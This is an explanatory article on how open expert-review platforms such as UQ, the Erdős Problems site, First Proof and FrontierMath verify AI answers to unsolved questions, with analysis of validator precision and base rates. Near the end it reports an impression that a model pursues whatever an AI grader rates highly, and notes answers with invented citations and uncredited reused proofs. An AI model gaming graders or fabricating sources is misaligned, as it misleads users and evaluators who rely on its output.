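# Community verification of AI-generated answers: how open expert review platforms evaluate models over time

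## What community verification of AI answers is

Community verification of AI-generated answers is the practice of publishing an AI system's answers to hard questions on an open website, where people who know the subject check them and post their findings. It is used for questions that have no answer key. Many of these are open problems in mathematics, but they can also be puzzles about an old computer or a half-remembered novel. Researchers began using the practice in 2025 to compare AI models. In 2026 mathematicians adopted it for AI-written proofs, which were arriving faster than anyone could read them.

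The usual way to measure a model is to score it once on a fixed benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. For example, someone writes 500 questions and records the right answer to each. The model answers all 500, a program compares its answers with the recorded ones, and the score is the share that match. The test is quick and cheap to run and can be reused for any number of models, but a person must solve every question beforehand.

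Without an answer key, the program has nothing to compare a model's answer with. A model may offer a proof of a conjecture that has been open since 1950, and the proof may be right or may contain a mistake that takes a specialist a week to find. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built a test from open problems, and in *FrontierMath Erdős* they describe several ways around this difficulty. Some testers use only questions whose answer is an object that a computer can check, such as a network with a certain property, but most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Adamczewski and Bloom require formalization, which means writing the statement and its proof in a language, in their case Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Formalization works for much more of mathematics, but it doesn't help with subjects such as mythology.

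The remaining option is to have people judge the answers. The organisers of First Proof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published, had thirty experts referee 39 AI submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom object that such judgments are subjective and that referees must repeat the work for every new system. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, four AI models grade the answers. This saves referees' time, but someone still has to check how often the models grade incorrectly.

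Community verification keeps human referees but lets anyone competent review answers, with no closing date. People still have to read each new answer, but earlier reviews stay visible, so the next reader of a question can see which approaches have failed and why.

Community verification takes place on a verification platform, an open site where people post questions, AI answers and expert reviews of those answers, and update them over time. It has four defining features. The questions are open, meaning that nobody had a settled answer when they were posted. The AI answers are public, and each remains a candidate answer until somebody settles whether it is correct. Reviewers, who check the candidate answers, post their verdicts publicly. The record also changes over time, so a question listed as unsolved this year may be listed as solved next year. A preference voting site, where visitors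 choose the better of two model answers, also collects public opinions, but visitors can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is true.

People who write about these platforms call the evaluation "asynchronous" because experts review answers at no fixed time. An answer posted in March may get its first expert review in August, after a newer model has answered the same question. A score therefore needs a date, since it depends on what experts had reviewed by then.

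A verdict can also be reversed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an example from Thomas Bloom's website, which lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and the status of each. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had, on its own, resolved an Erdős problem that no human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. This objection to the claim of being first held whether or not the proof was correct. A problem can also stay listed as "open" after it has been solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the site moved 111 problems from "open" to "solved", and some of the solutions were already years old.

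### Where the practice comes from

Lists of open problems are much older than the web. *The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014), a collection of unsolved problems in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, goes back to a 1965 meeting in a village near Sverdlovsk. A new issue has appeared every two to four years since. Each adds problems, carries over the old ones and comments briefly on solved ones. The editors keep an archive of solved problems with references to the full solutions. They also correct earlier entries, and have dropped a few problems as ill-conceived at their proposers' request. The notebook therefore had open questions and a changing record long before AI was involved, but a reader who spotted a mistake had to write to the editors and wait for the next issue.

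Journal peer review contributed the expert verdict, but it doesn't continue after publication. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, point out that journals and conferences organise reviewing around one decision, whether to publish. Later evidence, such as a failed attempt to reproduce a result, usually ends up somewhere else, and readers have to piece it together. There are sites for public discussion of published papers, but coverage is uneven because contributors choose what to look at. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that mathematicians know published papers often contain mistakes but rarely correct them in public. He had AI check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all the mistakes himself.

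Question-and-answer sites made expert checking visible to anyone. On MathOverflow, research mathematicians answer questions and correct each other in public. Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, read a sample of 100 questions on group theory and found that somebody acknowledged an error in 37% of the discussions. That figure covers only errors that people discussed, and Martin and Pease say they do not know how many went unnoticed. The discussions were less formal than journal articles. People wrote "I may be wrong but" and took corrections politely.

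On Stack Exchange sites, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, they can move the mark to another answer or remove it at any time. The FAQ advises askers to accept the answer that helped them most personally, so the mark is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

Bloom's site brought the list and the discussion together. He started it in early 2023 for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems had been solved, and he added comments in August 2025. Amateurs and professionals soon began checking each other's arguments there, and then AI-generated ones. Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians to take part, started a separate webpage that tracks AI contributions. Using that page, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to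 "solved", mostly by finding solutions already in the literature.

Sites built specifically for AI-written mathematics followed in 2026. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes one where people post AI-generated proofs for others to examine, repair and eventually certify. Trombetti has posted papers claiming to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook. He admits that he has not checked every detail himself, and part of the experiment is to see whether someone else will. On MathHelm (2026), a forum founded by seven mathematicians and computer scientists, researchers register under their real names and comment on AI-generated papers. They can question a single step without judging the whole paper.

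UQ, short for Unsolved Questions, turned all this into a method of evaluating models. A group led from Stanford released the project in August 2025. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, on subjects from theoretical computer science to science fiction. They proposed to evaluate models on them continuously, in place of "a static benchmark scored once". They argue that unsolved questions are usually hard and that somebody wants the answer, which is rarely true of an exam question. The project consists of the question set, AI screening procedures and a public site where experts review the models' answers. The site's front page, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, ranks models by verified count, which is the number of questions on which a model has an answer that human reviewers accepted.

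### One answer from start to finish

The following case is invented, but the stages and their order are UQ's.

In 2019 a librarian asked on a history site which workshop had printed an undated pamphlet. She described the paper, the ornaments and a capital R with a broken leg that appeared on every page. Many people read the question and voted for it, but nobody answered.

Some years later, the people who run the platform are choosing questions that are clear, difficult and capable of an objective answer. This one has been public for years without an answer, so they add it to the site as unsolved.

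In January a developer runs a model on the question and submits the result as a candidate answer. UQ asks for the names of the organisation and the system, the underlying model if there is one, and the full prompt, so that others can repeat the attempt. The answer names a printer in Leiden, on the grounds that the same broken R appears in an almanac he printed in 1641.

The next step is screening by a validator, an AI procedure meant to reject wrong candidate answers without access to the right one. It might infer the question from the answer and compare it with the actual question, then check for errors of fact and logic, and then assess the answer as a whole. Nie and colleagues prefer "validator" to "judge" or "verifier" because the main aim is to rule out false answers, and an answer that passes may still be wrong. The answer about the Leiden printer passes, but a good validator would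 have rejected it if the printer had died in 1630.

In May a historian of printing opens the page, finds a scan of the almanac, compares the letters and agrees that they match. Her review rates the answer's correctness and her own confidence separately, much as a referee's report does. She marks the answer correct with moderate confidence, and her review appears publicly beside it.

If that verdict satisfies the platform's operators, they mark the question as resolved and add one to the model's verified count. They may also post the answer under the librarian's original question if the history site's rules on AI-generated text allow it.

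In November another historian finds a bill of sale showing that the Leiden printer sold his type in 1643. The pamphlet's paper carries a watermark that nobody used before 1650. The first reviewer was right about the letter, but the pamphlet came from whoever bought the type. On a platform that keeps its record open, the question goes back to unsolved and the model loses its point, ten months after the developer submitted the answer. A rival model may move up the ranking that day without answering anything new.

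The set of questions also changes, since a platform's operators may retire solved questions and add new ones. Nie and colleagues plan to give each edition of their set a version identifier so that readers can tell which questions a score is based on. They suggest that a new edition might be due once qualified experts have confirmed that at least a fifth of the questions are solved.

### Precision, recall and base rate

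The validator and the reviewers both accept some answers and reject others. Either can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Three measures describe how well they filter answers.

Suppose that models submit 100 candidate answers and 20 of them are correct. The base rate, the share of all candidate answers that are correct, is 20%. A validator accepts 16 answers, of which 12 are correct. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The validator rejects the other 8 correct answers, and an expert may never look at them.

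Nie and colleagues prioritize precision over recall when they design validators. Hard questions often look easier than they are, so models produce convincing wrong answers, and an expert has to spend time on each one that passes validation.

Precision also depends on the base rate. The validator in the example passes 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If it checks 100 answers to harder questions and only 5 are correct, at the same rates it will pass 3 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones. Its precision falls from 75% to below 40%.

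## Choosing questions and finding out whether they are still open

A platform's operators affect the base rate of correct answers before any model responds, because they choose the questions. Easy questions produce many correct answers but barely distinguish good models from each other. Impossible or badly worded questions waste reviewers' time. The operators also have to find out whether each question is still open, which is harder than it sounds.

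### How UQ chose its 500 questions

Nie and colleagues picked 80 Stack Exchange sites by hand and collected about 3 million unanswered questions from them. Three rounds of filtering left 500, or about one in 6,000.

The first round applied fixed rules. A question had to be at least two years old, so that people had had time to answer it. It also had to be in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes and meet minimums that varied by site, from 200 to 2,000 views and from 5 to 75 net upvotes. If thousands of people read a question, dozens voted for it and nobody replied, it is probably hard. The question had to have no answers, not just no accepted answer, since an answer that the asker never accepted may still be right. Other rules removed questions with images, questions tagged "homework" and questions with "why" in the title, which tend to invite opinions. After this round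 33,916 questions remained, about 1% of the original pool.

The second round of filtering used AI models. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, tried to answer each question. Then o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for reasoning, read the question and the attempt, and judged whether the question was well defined, solvable in principle and had an objective answer. A question stayed in only if o4-mini judged that it met all three criteria in three separate runs. The model also estimated two probabilities, which Nie and colleagues averaged over the three runs. They removed questions if the estimated chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct exceeded 40%, because an ordinary model could probably answer them already. They also removed questions if the estimated chance that an expert could solve them exceeded 70%, because a specialist would find them routine. This round left 7,685 questions.

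After filtering, the average estimated chance that GPT-4o was right fell from 51.2% to 14.1%, and the average estimated chance that an expert could solve the question fell from 77.8% to 32.2%. This suggests that the remaining questions are much harder, but the filter selected on those same estimates, so they were bound to fall. The estimates are also one model's guesses about another model's answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a question it got wrong may be easy for a current one.

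In the third round, reviewers with PhD-level training looked at each question alongside its votes, its views and three answers from stronger models. They could treat clearly wrong or invented answers as a sign that the question was difficult. For the biggest sites, the team selected mostly by votes. It took the 200 most upvoted candidates from MathOverflow, 90 from Mathematics, 40 from Theoretical Computer Science and 35 from Science Fiction & Fantasy, reasoning that users of these sites had already moderated them heavily. These make up 365 of the 500 questions. For smaller sites, the reviewers mostly picked questions one at a time. Nie and colleagues say that their budget for human review was modest, and that more review could reduce their reliance on votes and views.

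UQ also has a "diamond" subset of 25 questions that had drawn unusual attention and were given extra human review. A question from Mathematics needed at least 2,000 views and 75 net upvotes to qualify, and one from MathOverflow needed 50 upvotes. All but three of the 25 come from those two sites and Theoretical Computer Science. The most upvoted question on UQ's site, from April 2013, has 873 votes. It asks for a proof of a known fact about the dimension of rings without using prime ideals, the usual tool.

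The team doesn't remove solved questions immediately. It checks from time to time whether a question has gained an accepted answer on Stack Exchange or on UQ's own platform, and may replace it in a later edition. A new edition might wait until a fifth of the set, or 100 questions, has been solved. In June 2026 UQ's front page listed ten questions as solved by models. People had solved two others by the time the paper came out, and Nie and colleagues kept both so that every model would be tested on the same 500. They have more than 7,000 other candidates in reserve, and visitors to the site can suggest Stack Exchange questions to add.

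### Unanswered is not the same as unsolved

UQ's rules check only whether anybody answered a question on Stack Exchange, so somebody may already know the answer to a question that passes. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may be unsolved only because nobody paid them enough attention, and that a model with good web search might settle those quickly.

In one of the two questions that people solved, someone wanted to identify a comic he had read in a Norwegian magazine, in which astronauts on Jupiter's moon Europa are thrown into a future ruled by a computer called Aries. The UQ team found a website that summarised the plot and named it as a Jeff Hawke story from 1971, so the answer was already online but hard to find. A model gets one point for solving this question, the same as for solving another in the set, which asks whether the plane can be split into two parts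 so that every disc of radius 1 lies half in one part and half in the other. Two mathematicians first posed that problem in a notebook of open problems.

The filters also use only a question's title, text and site name, and not the comments, where Stack Exchange users often leave hints and partial answers. One question in the set starts from the fractions and repeatedly adds the solutions of a certain kind of equation, and asks whether the collection of numbers keeps growing forever. OpenAI's o3-pro replied that nobody knows, and that a famous unproved conjecture would settle it. The asker approved of the reply but noted that much of it reflected points already made in the comments and in duplicates on MathOverflow. Nie and colleagues class the answer as correct, though borderline. It is a fair summary of what mathematicians know but leaves the main question open.

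### The Erdős Problems site

Mathematicians face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they have to search more than a century of published papers. On Thomas Bloom's site, "open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody has solved the problem. Many people learned this in October 2025.

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician, was trying out ChatGPT for literature searches when he entered an Erdős problem and the model gave him a reference to a solution. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and Scientific American reports that the two used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that the model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that the solutions were already in the literature,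 and Weil deleted the post.

Old solutions to Erdős's problems are easy to miss because their authors may never mention him. Google's Gemini model found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled Problem 1089, apparently without the author realising it. Finding such a remark is useful to anyone who keeps a list of open problems, but it is poor evidence that a model can prove something new. Anyone who takes a site's "open" label at face value will mistake a rediscovered solution for a new proof.

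In the following months, AI contributed mostly search, but Scientific American also describes many cases in which models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. The label "solved by AI" hides these differences. Terence Tao, whose wiki tracks the AI contributions, distinguishes several kinds. An AI may modify an existing solution, for instance by completing a partial one. It may also work with people, supplying a crucial calculation or proving a key step. Where AI contributes least, mathematicians write a difficult paper mostly by traditional means and use AI only for code, references or pictures.

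Quanta Magazine describes how Tao, commenting on Bloom's site, thought he had found a flaw in an argument that a mathematician named van Doorn had worked out without AI. Van Doorn convinced him in a quick series of comments that there was none. Sometimes reading the argument isn't enough, and someone also has to search the literature, as with Problem 333.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 652 problems listed as open on the site in August 2026. That figure is now too high. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected 68 statements from the open problems that seemed especially difficult and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Such problems are less likely to have a forgotten solution, since more specialists have tried to solve them. Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including both human and AI solutions. It labels each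 solution by whether it came from an official benchmark run, another of Epoch AI's own attempts or an outside source. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of similar quality.

Lists of open problems are hard to maintain because problems are being solved so quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems and people working closely with them solved dozens of open problems in a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who checked a problem's status in the summer of 2026 needs to check it again.

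### First Proof: keeping the answer secret

First Proof draws its questions from mathematicians' unpublished results, not from open problems. For the first batch, *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research, posted them in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anybody could try them, with any AI system and any amount of human help. The organisers had planned no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much the AI had done by itself.

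*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules for the second batch. Each contributor supplied a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They couldn't discuss the problem with an AI system unless its provider stored none of the conversation, and they agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. An expert checked each human proof.

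The contributors then tried the candidate problems on several strong models, with a limit of 30 minutes. Two problems turned out to be less new than their contributors had thought. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and an AI search found a reference from which the answer to the other followed quickly. The organisers dropped both, and none of the models solved any of the remaining ten. Nobody could try the problems beforehand on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems the organisers later tested, because it wasn't available without data storage.

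An unpublished result can closely resemble a published one. Three of the four systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting its author's published proof of a similar problem. Several of the solutions reused his phrasing, and even the letters he had used as labels, without citing him. On Problem 5, one system found a correct proof using an approach the problem's contributors hadn't used. Because a correct proof can differ from the secret human one, the human proof can't serve as an ordinary answer key, and Abouzaid and colleagues needed referees. Across the four systems, 7 of the 10 problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions.

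By the third batch, the best score was close to the maximum. First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls an AI model many times and checks its work, had solved 9 of 10 problems. The model it uses, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 7 on its own and cost $36, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil. Each problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. The next batch is due in January 2027.

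The great advantage of First Proof is that every problem has a short solution. A model that fails has therefore failed at something a person managed, whereas failure on an open problem may only mean that nobody can solve it. The drawback is that a correct answer is usually something a mathematician already knew. Requiring short proofs also excludes problems that need a long new theory. Each batch can be used only once because the organisers publish the solutions afterwards, so they have to find ten more problems and another group of referees for the next one. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

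### FrontierMath Open Problems: letting a program check

Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems includes only unanswered questions whose answers a computer can check. According to *FrontierMath*, the announcement of the pilot, one reason for starting it was that AI systems had solved several Erdős problems, but it was hard to know how much those problems mattered or how seriously anyone had tried to solve them before.

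The selection rules therefore require evidence that people have tried to solve a problem, whereas UQ's rules require views and votes. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians, including Bloom, reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets out four levels of importance. Even at the lowest level, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

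Each problem comes with its own checking program. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Finding one is extremely difficult, but a program can check a candidate in moments. This saves reviewers from reading every AI-generated proof, although Epoch AI still waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to its main chart.

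The restriction favours problems that ask for a concrete object, many of them in combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI accepts that AI may be especially good at these. It also means that some of the problems may have no solution of the required kind, because a program that checks proposed objects can't confirm that none exists. Epoch AI's rough guess is that at least 10% of the problems are unsolvable, and probably less than 40%. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and when Epoch AI included it there was little consensus about whether the conjecture was true. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it.

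Epoch AI (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its collection, which shows how often carefully chosen problems turn out to be unsuitable. In July 2026, when the collection reached 50 problems, Epoch AI removed two because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and a third because it was less important than the board had thought. Epoch AI later removed another because the required object might be too large for the program to check.

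Deciding who solved a problem has been just as awkward. In August 2026 a team used AI to help settle a question about the Mathieu group M23, a finite group of symmetries. One member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because it reserved the AI label for cases where the core ideas clearly came from AI. The next day it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, based on a report that credited three people and Claude. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI but that AI didn't solve alone.

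Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery. For the same reason, it doesn't give models percentage scores. The collection is useful for recording when AI first solves a problem of a given importance, but much less so for comparing two models released six months apart.

### Why most of the questions are mathematical

First Proof and both FrontierMath collections contain only mathematics. UQ was meant to be broader, but 395 of its 500 questions fall under Science, a Stack Exchange category that includes mathematics and computer science. Three sites, MathOverflow, Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science, supplied 349 of them. Biology, economics and medicine have one question each. Law, astronomy and 43 other sites that Nie and colleagues started with have none.

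Their counts show where the other subjects dropped out.

| Stack Exchange category | After fixed rules | After AI screening | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 21,344 | 6,167 | 395 |
| Technology | 8,994 | 152 | 52 |
| Life & Arts | 2,922 | 1,330 | 35 |
| Culture & Recreation | 394 | 27 | 16 |
| Business | 245 | 8 | 2 |

Science already made up 63% of the pool after the first round, which partly reflects who uses Stack Exchange. The AI screening then kept 29% of the Science questions and less than 2% of the Technology ones. GPT-4o could probably answer many of the programming questions, and the screening may have rejected others for lacking an objective answer.

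The team had more choice in the last round. The AI screening kept 1,330 Life & Arts questions, a larger share than it kept from Science. The team then took 35 of them, all from Science Fiction & Fantasy, compared with 200 from MathOverflow alone. With different quotas, the same pool could have produced a set with far more questions about books and films. Nie and colleagues say they don't regard their set as broadly representative of unsolved questions.

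The skew affects what the ranking can measure. A model that identified every half-remembered story in the set would gain 35 points, while one that solved every question from MathOverflow and Mathematics would gain 308. In June 2026, no model had a verified answer to any of the 51 questions in Life & Arts and Culture & Recreation.

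## Screening answers with AI before experts see them

Nie and colleagues ran eight models on all 500 of UQ's questions, producing 4,000 answers. At an hour per answer, checking them all would take about two years of full-time work. Hardly anyone could check them all alone, because the questions range from the dimension of rings to the origin of a forgotten comic. Every new model adds another 500 answers. UQ therefore screens the answers with a validator before experts see them. The validator passed 193 of the 4,000, just under 5%.

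Nie and colleagues favor precision over recall, so their screening can reject correct answers, and an answer that settles a 30-year-old problem is worth a good deal of wasted reading. But UQ keeps all the candidate answers on its site, so experts can still read the rejected ones, and another model may find the same solution later. Favoring precision may also keep experts reviewing, since they might stop after opening ten answers and finding them all wrong.

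### How UQ's validator works

The validator puts each answer through three checks in a fixed order. An answer that fails one check doesn't reach the next.

The first is cycle consistency, in which a model infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question. This catches answers that address a different question. Suppose the question is whether a property holds for every ring, and the answer proves it only for finite rings. Even if the proof is correct, the inferred question will be about finite rings and won't match.

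Next, the model checks the answer for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic. Finally, it judges whether the whole answer is accurate and complete. Weaker models' answers tended to fail early. Answers from Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often passed the first check and failed the second, which suggests they were fluent and on topic but factually unreliable.

A model can give different verdicts on the same answer when it runs twice, so Nie and colleagues tried two ways of making its verdicts more consistent. In repeated sampling, the model judges the answer several times, starting afresh each time. In iterated reflection, it reconsiders its earlier verdict. Both methods need a rule for combining the verdicts. Majority voting accepts an answer if more than half are positive, and unanimous voting accepts it only if all are.

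UQ's standard pipeline uses o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. It runs each of its three checks three times and accepts an answer only if all nine verdicts are positive. A stricter version runs the same pipeline with both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and requires both models to accept the answer.

These checks work on questions in any subject. A validator built for programming could instead run the code against difficult test cases, one for physics could check that the units balance, and one for mathematics could use Lean. Nie and colleagues expect such validators to be much more precise, but they chose general checks because each specialized validator would cover only a small part of UQ's range.

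### The test on Humanity's Last Exam

Measuring a validator requires answers already known to be right or wrong, which UQ's own questions can't provide. Nie and colleagues instead used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a fixed benchmark of very hard questions written by experts, whose answer key is usable but contains some errors. They left out multiple-choice questions, sampled 500 of the rest at random, and had five models answer 100 each. The validators then judged the 500 answers without seeing the key.

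The table compares several pipelines with a baseline prompt that simply asks a model whether the answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, both acceptances and rejections, that were right. The counts in the second and third columns were calculated from the percentages that Nie and colleagues published.

| Validator | Answers accepted | Correct among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
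|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 13.3% | 90.8% | 21.6% |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 441 | 63 | 14.3% | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | 20.7% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| o3-mini, three-round pipeline | 385 | 61 | 15.8% | 93.9% | 34.4% |
| o3, three-round pipeline | 71 | 22 | 31.0% | 34.4% | 81.7% |
| o3, five-round pipeline | 61 | 16 | 26.2% | 25.4% | 81.5% |
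| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must accept | 40 | 16 | 40.0% | 24.6% | 85.4% |

Of the 500 answers, 65 (13%) were correct. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 445 answers with a precision of 13.3%, barely better than choosing at random. The o3 pipeline was far more useful because about a third of the answers it accepted were correct, but it also rejected two thirds of the correct answers.

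The choice of model mattered more than the number of checks. The three-round pipeline run on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, accepted 385 answers, while o3 accepted 246 without the pipeline. Nie and colleagues also raised o3's accuracy from 58% to 71% by replacing the plain prompt with a structured one about correctness. Most of that gain came from rejecting more answers, since precision rose by only about one point and recall fell from 78% to 50%.

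Making a validator stricter doesn't reliably make it more precise. When o3 ran the correctness check three times and accepted only answers that passed every time, it accepted 55, of which 16 were correct. With five runs it accepted 34, of which 9 were correct, so precision fell slightly. Going from three rounds to five in the full pipeline also lowered precision slightly. Nie and colleagues point out that many classifiers produce a probability, so users can gradually raise the threshold for acceptance. The validators in their study have no such setting, and an extra round may remove a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

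One likely reason is that the runs aren't independent. If o3 misses a gap in an argument once, it will probably miss it again, so a fourth or fifth vote adds little except another chance to reject a sound answer. Invented citations are a good example. Many answers that passed UQ's validator cited works that don't exist. The validator can't look up references, however many times it votes, because its reasoning models don't search the web. This matters most in subjects such as history, where the quality of an answer often depends on its sources.

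A second model can help because it may miss different errors. The two-model pipeline accepted 16 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, while requiring three unanimous votes on correctness from o3 let through 16 correct answers and 39 wrong ones. Adding models indiscriminately didn't work. When five models voted on correctness by majority, they accepted 328 answers, of which only 59 were correct, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When three models debated each answer, they accepted 93, of which 23 were correct.

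Reflection produced mixed results. For o3, five rounds of reflection with a unanimous vote kept 28 correct answers with slightly better precision than five separate runs, which kept 9. Nie and colleagues report that Claude also benefited from reflection, but some of that evidence is weak. The percentages for Claude's five rounds fit a sample of 81 answers, 16 of them correct, rather than the full 500. About 20% of the answers in such a sample are correct before any screening, so a precision of 23% is a small gain.

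The figures for Claude's three-round pipeline have the same problem. Nie and colleagues cite Claude's rise in precision, from 13% with the plain prompt to 20% with the pipeline, as an example of what pipelines can do. Unless one of the published figures is a misprint, the pipeline's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 18% of the answers it judged were correct. In that case, it passed 16% of the correct answers and 14% of the wrong ones. The pipeline made Claude accept far fewer answers, but hardly improved its ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

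### Accuracy, precision and the base rate

The two-model pipeline had the highest accuracy in the test, 85.4%, but that figure is misleading because 435 of the 500 answers were wrong. The pipeline accepted 16 of the 65 correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so 427 of its verdicts were right (16 acceptances and 411 rejections). A validator that rejected every answer would have been useless, since it would have found no correct answers, but its accuracy would have been 87%.

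Accuracy is misleading here because nearly all the answers are wrong, so a validator gets most of its score from rejecting answers. The same imbalance inflates agreement in a smaller check that Nie and colleagues ran on 25 of UQ's own questions. Human reviewers and the validator agreed on 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but only one of the 25 was correct, so a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 96%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.468, usually considered moderate. Agreement was 100% for the other three models, but only because the reviewers and the validator rejected every answer.

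Precision is more informative, though the 40% figure is uncertain. It comes from only 40 accepted answers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The two-model pipeline was also the best of 43 combinations of model and strategy that Nie and colleagues tried on the same questions, so its result is probably partly due to luck.

A short formula shows how much precision depends on the base rate. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. Out of N answers, πN are correct and the validator passes πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are wrong, and it passes (1 − π)fN of those. When the first number is divided by the sum of the two, N cancels:

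precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the two-model pipeline, r is 16/65, or 24.6%, and f is 24/435, or 5.5%. With a base rate π of 13%, the formula gives the 40% precision that Nie and colleagues measured. If r and f stayed the same, precision would be about 8% at a base rate of 2% and about 82% at a base rate of 50%.

Screening can be useful even when its precision is low. Suppose models submit 1,000 answers and 20 are correct. Without a validator, an expert has to read about 50 answers for each correct one. The two-model pipeline would pass about 5 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, so the expert would read 59 answers, or about 12 for each correct one. However, the expert would not see the other 15 correct answers.

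For a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of r to f, which is how many times as likely a correct answer is to pass as a wrong one. This ratio was about 4.5 for the two-model pipeline, 3 for the o3 pipeline, 1.7 for o3 with the plain prompt and barely above 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the plain prompt. A model that rejects every answer can score well on accuracy but not on this ratio.

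In practice, r and f won't stay constant. Recall is probably lower on harder questions, because a validator is less able to follow a correct argument. The false-pass rate depends on how persuasive the wrong answers are, and models may become more persuasive. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, a false-pass rate measured on 2025 answers is too low for current ones.

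UQ's results suggest that precision fell when the validator moved from HLE to unsolved questions. The o3 pipeline, which UQ used for its published pass rates, had a precision of 31% on HLE. On UQ, human reviewers managed to check 91 questions with a passing answer and confirmed a correct one for 10. Part of the difference may be that wrong answers are easier to settle than right ones, so reviewers settled more of them. Precision would also fall if a smaller share of the answers were correct to begin with.

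### Is checking easier than answering?

Screening by AI makes sense only if a model can recognise a correct answer to a question it couldn't have answered itself. This is plausible, since most people find it easier to check a completed crossword than to fill one in. Nie and colleagues call the difference between a model's ability to answer and its ability to judge answers the generator-validator gap. They measured it by having models answer the HLE questions and then judge each other's answers. The strongest OpenAI model in that comparison, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged answers with 65% accuracy. From weaker to stronger models, accuracy at judging also rose faster than accuracy at answering.

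These two percentages aren't comparable. Most HLE questions in the sample have so many possible wrong answers that guessing scores close to zero. A verdict has only two possible values, and a model that always rejected would have scored far above 65%. Some of the apparent improvement in judging also comes from models becoming stricter. With the same plain prompt, o3-mini accepted 441 answers and o3 accepted 246. Accepting fewer answers raises accuracy when most answers are wrong.

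Strictness explains only part of the improvement. With the plain prompt, a correct answer was 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to get past o3-mini, and 1.7 times as likely to get past o3. So the stronger model was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but by much less than the accuracy figures imply.

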